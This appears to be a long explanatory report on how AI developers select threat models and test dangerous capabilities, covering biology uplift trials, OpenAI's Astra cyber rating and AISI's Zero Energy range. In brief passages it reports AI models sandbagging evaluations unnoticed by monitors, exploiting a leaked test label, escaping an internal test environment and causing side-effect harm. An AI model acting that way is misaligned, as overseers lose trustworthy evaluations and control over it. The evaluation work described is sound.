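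Some threat models have no such bottleneck. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* starts from an attack that does $100 billion of damage. This would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week, about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid has caused. Attackers could try to damage critical equipment physically, or to start a cascading blackout and then keep it going. GovAI found no single narrow technical obstacle on either route. Attackers appear to be limited by their ability to run the operation as a whole. To assess this danger, a company would need evidence about whether a model can help people plan and coordinate a long campaign, which a test of one hacking skill can't provide.

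### Choosing which threats to track

Analysts can think of many more threat models than a company can test, so companies need a way to choose among them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out five criteria. The company prepares for a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI's Tracked Categories are the abilities that meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI has established tests and safeguards for these. Its Research Categories cover abilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. They include acting independently over long periods, sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests for them. Self-replication and nuclear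 threats were on the Preparedness team's original list in 2023, so under the criteria they moved to a category with fewer established protections.

"Measurable" is the most questionable of the five criteria. A company can't enforce a threshold without some way of telling that a model has crossed it, but whether a danger is measurable depends on the state of testing rather than the size of the danger. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in tests, is difficult to detect by testing, yet it would make the results in every Tracked Category unreliable. OpenAI keeps sandbagging on a research list, which at least gives someone a reason to work on it.

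The Frontier Model Forum's version has four criteria and leaves out measurability. The model must add risk beyond what existing tools create, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, and the harm must be sudden or potentially irreversible. The Forum says an unlikely risk can still be credible but warns developers against becoming too speculative, and it gives no rule for where to draw the line.

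Anthropic weighs its criteria against each other and doesn't require a danger to meet them all. Appendix 7.1 of the February report gives two considerations besides expected damage, a clear role for AI and a comparison with history. One is whether work on a threat would prepare the company for other threats, which is partly why sabotage is on the list. The other is how hard it would be to get early warning. If the first clear sign of a danger is likely to be the disaster itself, the company has more reason to concentrate on prevention.

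Anthropic deliberately keeps its list of threats short. It argues that concentrating on a few produces stronger safeguards, some of which will also protect against other dangers, while covering many would leave its staff too little time for each. This is reasonable, but it makes the decision to leave a threat off the list important.

### Anthropic and offensive cyber

The most disputed omission is offensive cyber, the use of AI to break into or damage computer systems. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes sabotage, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, a danger OpenAI has tracked since 2023.

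Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's February revision removed the policy's references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to see these risks as unlikely to end in catastrophe. Removing cyber operations was a smaller change than it looks, because the old policy had never made them a formal category and had only listed them as a capability under "active assessment".

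Their guess fits Anthropic's criteria. Even NotPetya's $10 billion of damage is small compared with a pandemic that killed millions of people. John Halstead, a researcher at GovAI, similarly said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that past damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things".

The early-warning criterion is another reason to leave cyber out. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, so staff can watch the danger develop. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company tries to measure how much AI adds to the speed, scale and depth of real attacks. Nobody has a comparable set of cases for engineered pandemics. The February report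 therefore mentions cyberattacks under the company's threat-intelligence research, not in its list of priority threats.

Critics reply that Anthropic already has to treat cyber as a major danger. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) called the omission odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thought the company needed to deal with them anyway. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic's report has no chapter, rating or threshold for cyber, even though cyber accounts for more of the report's changes than any other subject. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment mainly because of what its models did in a cyber test run by the UK AI Security Institute. It had also delayed the general release of a model because of its hacking ability.

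Anthropic can clearly act on a cyber danger without a formal threshold, but it lacks a rule, written in advance, that outsiders could check. OpenAI has such a rule because its framework defines a Critical level for cyber. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed its next model in August because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Readers can compare that decision with the published rule.

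The historical argument for the omission is also weaker than the damage figures suggest. According to GovAI, modest changes to the code of WannaCry and NotPetya could have made both far worse. Hacking is also part of other threats on Anthropic's list. Its sabotage threat model includes AI systems that insert and exploit security flaws, so work on cyber would help with sabotage too, and Anthropic treats this kind of overlap as a reason to prioritize a threat. The omission is defensible if the list is only for dangers that could rival a pandemic alone. Even then, Anthropic would do better to publish a cyber threshold elsewhere.

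### Asking outsiders, exploring and rehearsing

Selection criteria apply only to dangers that somebody has already proposed. To find others, OpenAI ran a public Preparedness Challenge in 2023, offering $25,000 in credits for using its models to each of up to ten entrants who described unusual but plausible ways to misuse AI. OpenAI received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages and graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, scale of damage and clarity. The best entries included a proof of concept and showed what AI added to the attack. The company also used the challenge to look for recruits.

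The ten winning ideas included causing a financial crisis in a strategically important country, using radio frequencies to disrupt flight paths and crash planes, and interfering with patients' medication doses. Some, such as finding targets for blackmail, were familiar crimes made easier. About 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, including radicalisation and political influence, which was already on the Preparedness team's list. This suggests that when a company asks many people for unknown dangers, most propose ones that are already widely discussed. None of the winners that OpenAI named became a separate category in its 2025 framework, although an idea can still be useful if it leads to a new test within an existing category.

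In open-ended red teaming, testers explore what a model can do without a fixed list of abilities to check, and follow up whatever looks alarming. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) notes that testers are still limited by the prompts they think of, the test environments they build and the hazards they have already imagined, and that a model may conceal some of its abilities. When testers find a dangerous behaviour, they have proved that it is possible and may have learned which safeguard failed, but they may also find nothing because they looked in the wrong place. The Frontier Model Forum suggests also studying how people use models after release and consulting experts in fields that the existing categories don't cover.

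Companies also prepare for disasters by working through scenarios. In October 2026 NDTV relayed an Axios report that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately discussing what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. They were thinking particularly of a cyberattack on banks, the internet, electricity or water, which has no threat model of its own in Anthropic's policy. In one scenario, a swarm of AI agents escapes from an internal test environment. In another, someone finds a new way to misuse a model that is already available. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams consider various scenarios in preparedness exercises and don't treat them as inevitable.

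A rehearsal can expose weaknesses in a company's response, such as two managers each assuming the other has the authority to shut down a model. It is less likely to reveal an unknown danger. The rehearsed scenario was a larger version of a recent incident, the escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July. The planning was also partly political, since the companies hoped to influence the laws that leaders might consider after a disaster. Several industry insiders told Axios that a major incident could happen within six to twelve months, but this is their opinion, and the rehearsal is not evidence for it.

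Another technique is the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center did one on AI-enabled terrorism, using the same thresholds of harm as California's law. Stephen Casper, a co-author, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that the most likely dangers are biological, chemical and cyber. He expects attackers to use either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

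Casper argues that a company that controls all access to its model can combine training, filters and user monitoring as safeguards, and that the best combinations work well. But someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals for a few thousand dollars at most. Casper says about 15,000 such "uncensored" models are already available on Hugging Face. The pre-mortem therefore identifies a weak point that one company's threat models can easily miss, because even if the company protects its own models well, an attacker may use someone else's.

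Casper also thinks that a major incident will happen eventually, and that there is a credible risk of one within months or a year or two. He bases the timing largely on open models staying about six months behind the best closed ones, and he is less certain about biological and chemical attacks. This forecast needs its own evidence, because a pre-mortem assumes that the attack took place and so can't show how likely it was.

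### Dark speculation

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to put numbers on such stories. They argue that being unable to list every event that needs a probability is a deeper problem for AI risk analysis than not knowing the probabilities. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, a mistake that the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem. Their remedy, "dark speculation", is to imagine catastrophes one by one and estimate the cost and likelihood of each.

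The idea comes from insurance. A US government programme for terrorism insurance asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The description gives the street corner, time of day and wind direction, so an insurer can work out which of its customers are inside the contaminated area rather than guess.

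For AI, the cycle would have six steps:

1. An agency, which could be a government body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. The story says which people and AI systems are involved, what each of them does and in what order.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
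3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real events and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimates.
6. It writes another story, and the cycle starts again.

In simplified form, the fourth step is an expected-harm sum with yearly rates in place of probabilities:

expected yearly loss = (r₁ × c₁) + (r₂ × c₂)

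where r₁ and c₁ are the yearly rate and average cost of the kinds of disaster that have already happened, and r₂ and c₂ are the same quantities for imagined ones. Suppose that a $1 billion disaster has happened once every five years, and that the underwriters expect an imagined $100 billion disaster once every 200 years. The expected yearly loss is $200 million from the first and $500 million from the second, or $700 million in total. An analyst who looked only at past events would say $200 million.

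Carpenter and colleagues call the difference the bias of the analyst who doesn't speculate, and calculate it as (π − 1) × r₂ × c₂, where π is the chance that this analyst would have thought of the imagined disaster anyway. The bias is −$500 million if π is zero and −$400 million if π is 0.2.

This formula measures bias relative to the underwriters' estimate, which may itself be wrong. If the imagined disaster happens only once in 2,000 years, the correct total is $250 million, and the analyst who ignored it was closer than the underwriters were. The paper allows for errors in the estimated losses but assumes they average to zero. Nobody can check this assumption for disasters that have never happened. If underwriters consistently overestimate or underestimate losses, repeating the cycle won't correct the error.

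The main protection against exaggeration is to keep the storytellers and the underwriters separate. Someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to believe it, while an independent underwriter can give it a probability close to zero. This works only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the stories become more extreme. If they share the storytellers' alarm, a single story can push the total above the level at which a regulator would delay or ban the technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it.

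The strongest part of the proposal is that its stories can be useful even if the probabilities are wrong. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include at least one point at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to produce a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. Defenders could intervene by detecting the requests to the model, checking laboratories for the materials, or warning passengers. They can judge whether these measures would work without knowing whether such an attack is likely once in ten years or once in a thousand.

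The paper acknowledges most of the method's limits. Storytellers may favour events that are dramatic, familiar or within their own expertise. The model treats disasters as independent, but a newly discovered attack method could produce several in a row. Published stories could give attackers ideas, so some might have to stay secret. A misaligned AI system might choose an action that nobody had imagined. The paper also warns that people who speculate a great deal may become overconfident about the dangers they haven't thought of. It offers a mathematical argument and a design for an institution, but no trial of the cycle with real storytellers and underwriters.

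Neither dark speculation nor the other methods can establish that a list of dangers is complete, although a real event can reveal an omission. In February, Anthropic's sabotage threat model included harm from innocent mistakes as well as from dangerous goals. By August, according to Mowshowitz, the threat model concentrated on intentional harm and explicitly excluded honest mistakes. He contrasts this with the failures at OpenAI that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Most of that harm was a side effect of models pursuing other ends, and it included accidental damage to OpenAI's training process. This is one reason he disputes Anthropic's claim that its list of eight pathways is sufficient.

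## Controlled tests of dangerous capabilities

Once analysts find the bottleneck in a threat model, they can test whether an AI model gets past it. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers usually give the model a task and score the result. In an uplift trial, they give people a task and compare those who can use the model with those who can't.

### Building an evaluation

OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026, are a good example of the usual procedure. OpenAI describes them in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the document a developer publishes about its testing of a new model. OpenAI thinks practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing lab work and rarely write down.

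Testers can't ask a model to make a weapon, so they choose a safer task that depends on the same skill. For one of OpenAI's tests, scientists wrote out laboratory procedures they had used, added realistic mistakes and described how each experiment failed. The model had to work out what had gone wrong.

Next, the testers try to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation, because a determined attacker would do the same. OpenAI's framework calls for the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. It also calls for a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since refusals can greatly affect scores. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. The model had declined to answer many of the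 questions fully, and when OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%.

A score also needs a human baseline. OpenAI gave the questions about failed experiments to 12 scientists with PhDs and took the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its indicative threshold. This is a score, chosen in advance, at which the company has reason to think that a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI ran four tests of this kind for its High threshold in biology:

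| Test | Human baseline | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images (322 questions) | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (108 questions) | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice (60 questions) | Most common expert answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
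| Errors in unpublished procedures (156 questions) | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds after OpenAI adjusted for refusals, and as a precaution the company treats it as High. The thresholds are not very precise because the baseline included only 12 scientists. The 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people, and a different group of 12 could have moved it by several points.

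The tests for OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology measure design ability, because that threshold concerns new agents. The model had to predict unpublished experimental results from outside scientists, which it can't have memorised. OpenAI had no comparable group of experts to measure the model against, so it chose preliminary thresholds for the tests using expert advice, including a survey of 14 outside specialists. Astra fell short on all four tests, narrowly on one (0.53 against a threshold of 0.60) and widely on another (0.45 against 0.75).

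Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI is retiring an older design test partly because some versions of the model found a label in the test's settings containing "single_true", which revealed that each question had exactly one right answer. The testers had meant to keep this from the model.

### Uplift trials

Researchers use experiments designed like drug trials to test whether a person could do something dangerous with a model's help, since a high test score doesn't show this. They randomly assign participants to a group that has the model or a control group that doesn't, so that skill and motivation are likely to be similar in both. They decide in advance which outcome to measure, and they need enough participants to distinguish a real effect from luck.

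*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, which had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

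The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 76 of them to use the internet only, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had first taken a four-hour course in using such models. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. The people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

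The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

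The interval is so wide because hardly any participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the main result is weak evidence that the models don't help, although it counts against the very large effects some people had feared.

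Other results point to a modest benefit. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 1.4 times, if five in 100 novices would succeed unaided, seven would succeed with AI. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

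The same models had done far better on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often don't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong. The models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

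Uplift looks much larger when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience attempted longer computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. A company that measured only this kind of uplift would have badly overestimated how much 2025 models could help someone with laboratory work.

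Anthropic's trials fall between these two designs, because they test written plans for laboratory work. The company's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports two of them. In the first, biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole effort fail. Anthropic had decided to consider the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 of these failures.

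Six people worked with only the internet, 10 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 with Mythos Preview. The Mythos group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. Anthropic says the Mythos group did significantly better than the internet-only group, but nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best one still had two critical failures. In five further runs, Mythos Preview worked alone and averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the group using it.

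With groups this small, one or two unusually good biologists can shift an average. An earlier trial suggests that the comparisons are unstable. Participants using Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 critical failures, which would make the older model more helpful than the newer one. However, those participants had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. The Mythos Preview trial supports the conclusion that the model helps trained biologists plan, but it doesn't show precisely how much.

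In the second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to draw up a plan for a catastrophic biological agent, and outside experts graded the plans. The graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic had said in advance that if at least a third of the experts gave a 4, it would treat this as a sign that the model might help create new weapons. Several experts complained that the model tended to suggest complicated approaches over simple ones and failed to challenge bad assumptions.

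Anthropic concluded, partly from these results, that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for new weapons. The company found it hard to be confident about whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons, and it applied strong safeguards without deciding.

### August 2026: "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's determination about Astra is the clearest public example of a company using such evidence to rate a model at its highest level of danger, in this case for hacking. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) in many hardened real-world systems, meaning ones configured to resist attack, without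 human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only the goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had drawn this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests run over the previous few days and the views of experts. The announcement gave no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

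Even so, as a precaution, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that didn't meet the new requirements and monitored the model wherever it could take actions. Under the framework, staff are supposed to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

A "cannot rule out" standard reverses the usual burden of proof. Normally, a company treats a model as below a threshold until tests suggest otherwise, so a missing or badly run test makes release easier. If the company has to rule the danger out, such a test is instead a reason to restrict the model. Staff who want to lift the restrictions then have to give the model a serious chance to succeed at the dangerous task and show that it fails.

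Taking precautions before a danger is confirmed makes sense when missing the danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose that releasing a Critical model without adequate safeguards would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one for a few weeks. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance that a model is Critical is greater than 1 in 100. The weakness of this approach is that tests can leave that much doubt about many models. No test can completely rule out a dangerous ability, so OpenAI has to decide how much doubt justifies acting, and it has not published a figure.

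OpenAI also doesn't apply this reasoning everywhere. It concluded that Astra was not Critical in biology because the model scored below four preliminary thresholds. Yet OpenAI treats test results as only a lower bound on a model's ability, so a score just below a threshold, such as Astra's 0.53 against 0.60 on one test, is only weak evidence that the model couldn't reach it. The company's stronger argument is that Astra fell far short on other tests of the same broad ability.

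The company likewise judged that Astra had not reached High in AI self-improvement, a level it defines as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. In one test, Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. This score was below the company's indicative threshold. The Critical level is much higher and would require either a superhuman research agent or progress between generations of models at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months.

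### September 2026: the rating confirmed

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, making it the first model the company had placed at that level. This time OpenAI gave evidence, and it added more in the system card two days later.

On ExploitBench, an automated test built from 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI didn't fully trust this result, because the flaws were old enough to have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days.

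The most persuasive evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combine them into a working attack. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system.

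Irregular, an outside security company, tested two models, Astra and Sol, on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's rating was cautious and reasonable, although this evidence doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold, which requires a model to succeed against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI described complete attacks on two hardened products, and its outside tester found none on targets it considered fully hardened, so a strict reader could have waited for more evidence. However, the framework requires OpenAI to judge all the evidence together, and a model that can break into a current browser in less than two days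 without expert guidance is already close to the capability the threshold was meant to identify.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, including some training runs, while it strengthened safeguards. It then judged those safeguards sufficient and still released the model two days after confirming the rating, with tighter limits on advanced cyber work. Once a company has accepted that a model is dangerous, evidence about the safeguards matters most. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's training, so the company also depends on filters and monitoring to stop them.

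### December 2026: an outside test

On December 1, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a separate test of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range (a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack) called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal, and its security was much stronger.

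Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for offices, management systems and laboratories. The models started on a machine with access to the network but no passwords. AISI told them to obtain a credential for the main administrator account in the research section and gave them no hints. They had to form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

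Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An infrastructure fault ended its other run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took about 15 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These prices matter for threat models because almost any criminal could afford them.

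OpenAI's laboratory attacks had mainly tested the first route to Critical, finding and exploiting unknown flaws. AISI's range is closer to the second, because the models received only a goal and had to work out the whole attack. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report, AISI thinks both models' behaviour supports OpenAI's Critical rating. AISI published this three months after Astra's release, so it is an after-the-fact check on OpenAI's decision.

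A mistake in the network's setup made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The results therefore show what the models can do once inside a network, but not whether they could have broken in. The mistake can't account for the whole result, since Sol failed on the same range.

Other conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, although its machines had automated protection. One standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results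 were not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to act on the results, partly because many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

### Saturation

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. No model had completed the institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company, until April. AISI had underestimated progress before. In November 2025 it estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear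 all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

Developers' own tests saturate in the same way. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking test. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to identify High cyber capability and is considering retiring two of its four tests for High capability in biology.

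Saturation most weakens claims that a model is safe. A model that failed Anthropic's suite of AI research problems clearly lacked abilities it would need to speed up AI research substantially, but Mythos Preview beat the top human threshold on every problem. This doesn't prove that it can automate research, because the problems are short and clearly scored, unlike much of a researcher's work, but the suite can no longer be used to show that a model is below the danger level.

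When that happens, staff have to rely on softer evidence. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked at whether its models were improving faster than before and asked its own researchers about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic calls the first "highly noisy and backward-looking" and the second "inherently subjective". Employees who use a model every day notice failures that a test would miss, but they are also judging their own company's product and may not know how well it would perform for other users.

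New tests help with saturation for a while. OpenAI uses unpublished biological data and newly disclosed software flaws in its tests, which also reduces the chance that a model has memorised the answers. But a good test can take months to build, and a new model may solve it soon after testers first use it.

### Weak elicitation

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not elicit it. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, a model must make a piece of code run faster, and the company equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Testing with only the standard scaffold would therefore have wrongly placed the model below the eight-hour threshold.

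AISI expects that larger budgets, better scaffolds or human guidance could all have improved the results on Zero Energy. These changes would affect only the speed and cost of a model that already succeeds in every run, but a model that failed, such as Sol, might have succeeded with another week or better tools.

In uplift trials, elicitation also depends on how well the participants use the model. Four hours of training may be too little to prepare a novice for eight weeks of laboratory work, and a real attacker could spend months learning to use a model well. But it isn't clear that more practice would help, because Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models have since improved and partly because their participants had no specialised biology tools.

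A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without its monitors noticing.

### From a task to a catastrophe

Even a perfectly run test covers only part of a threat model. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would have to find or build. Participants also did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into one project. Anthropic points out that a flawless written procedure would still leave a large gap, because the laboratory work is difficult even for experts. Companies also cannot ethically test some later steps, such as producing a weapon in quantity and using it.

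The same is true of hacking. AISI says that its ranges have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. On a real network, a careless move might alert someone who shuts the intruder out. Causing harm on the scale that OpenAI defines as severe would also require much more than obtaining one administrator's credential. The attackers would have to do lasting damage to many organisations, or to one on which very many people depend, before defenders could recover.

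Staff therefore can't infer how likely a disaster is from success in every run on Zero Energy. However, the steps missing from the test don't always lower the risk. A test of the model alone leaves out human attackers who could help it when it gets stuck, and AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help an attacker.

### Safety margins and acting before proof

Developers reply that they allow for these weaknesses by leaving a wide margin. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers when it compares a model with its High thresholds in biology. Anthropic runs its automated biology tests on several versions of a model, including one without safeguards, and reports the highest score. Both companies also set some of their warning levels well below the ability to cause a catastrophe. One example is the ability to troubleshoot experiments as well as a good scientist, which falls far short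 of being able to make a weapon.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how wide the safety margin is, and Hong and colleagues' trial is one of the few checks on it. In June 2025, OpenAI announced stronger protections because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. The trial began that month and included OpenAI's newest models, but novices gained only a modest benefit. OpenAI had therefore acted before anyone had shown a large uplift in the laboratory, as a safety margin is meant to ensure. The company accepts that further laboratory studies might change its view that Astra needs to be treated as High.

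Developers also have reason to act before they have proof, because getting it takes time. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time companies had released more capable models. A developer that waited for such a trial before adding safeguards would always be responding to the previous generation of models. For Astra, 25 days passed between OpenAI's first announcement and its confirmation. If the company had waited for confirmation, its staff would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under weaker controls.

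Restricting a model that poses little danger also has a downside, because defenders lose a useful tool. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it would like, including finding and repairing security flaws. OpenAI initially limited the model's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

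## Statistics of events that have not been observed

Capability tests show whether a model can do something dangerous. Staff also need to know how often a released model will do it, but their tests may produce no examples of the worst outputs. Doctors have long had the same problem. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death still has to tell the next patient how risky it is.

### The rule of three

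Suppose a model has an unknown probability p of giving a harmful answer to any one query. Testers send it n queries, and no result affects another. The chance that all n answers are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. By convention, they take the value at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

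p ≈ 3/n

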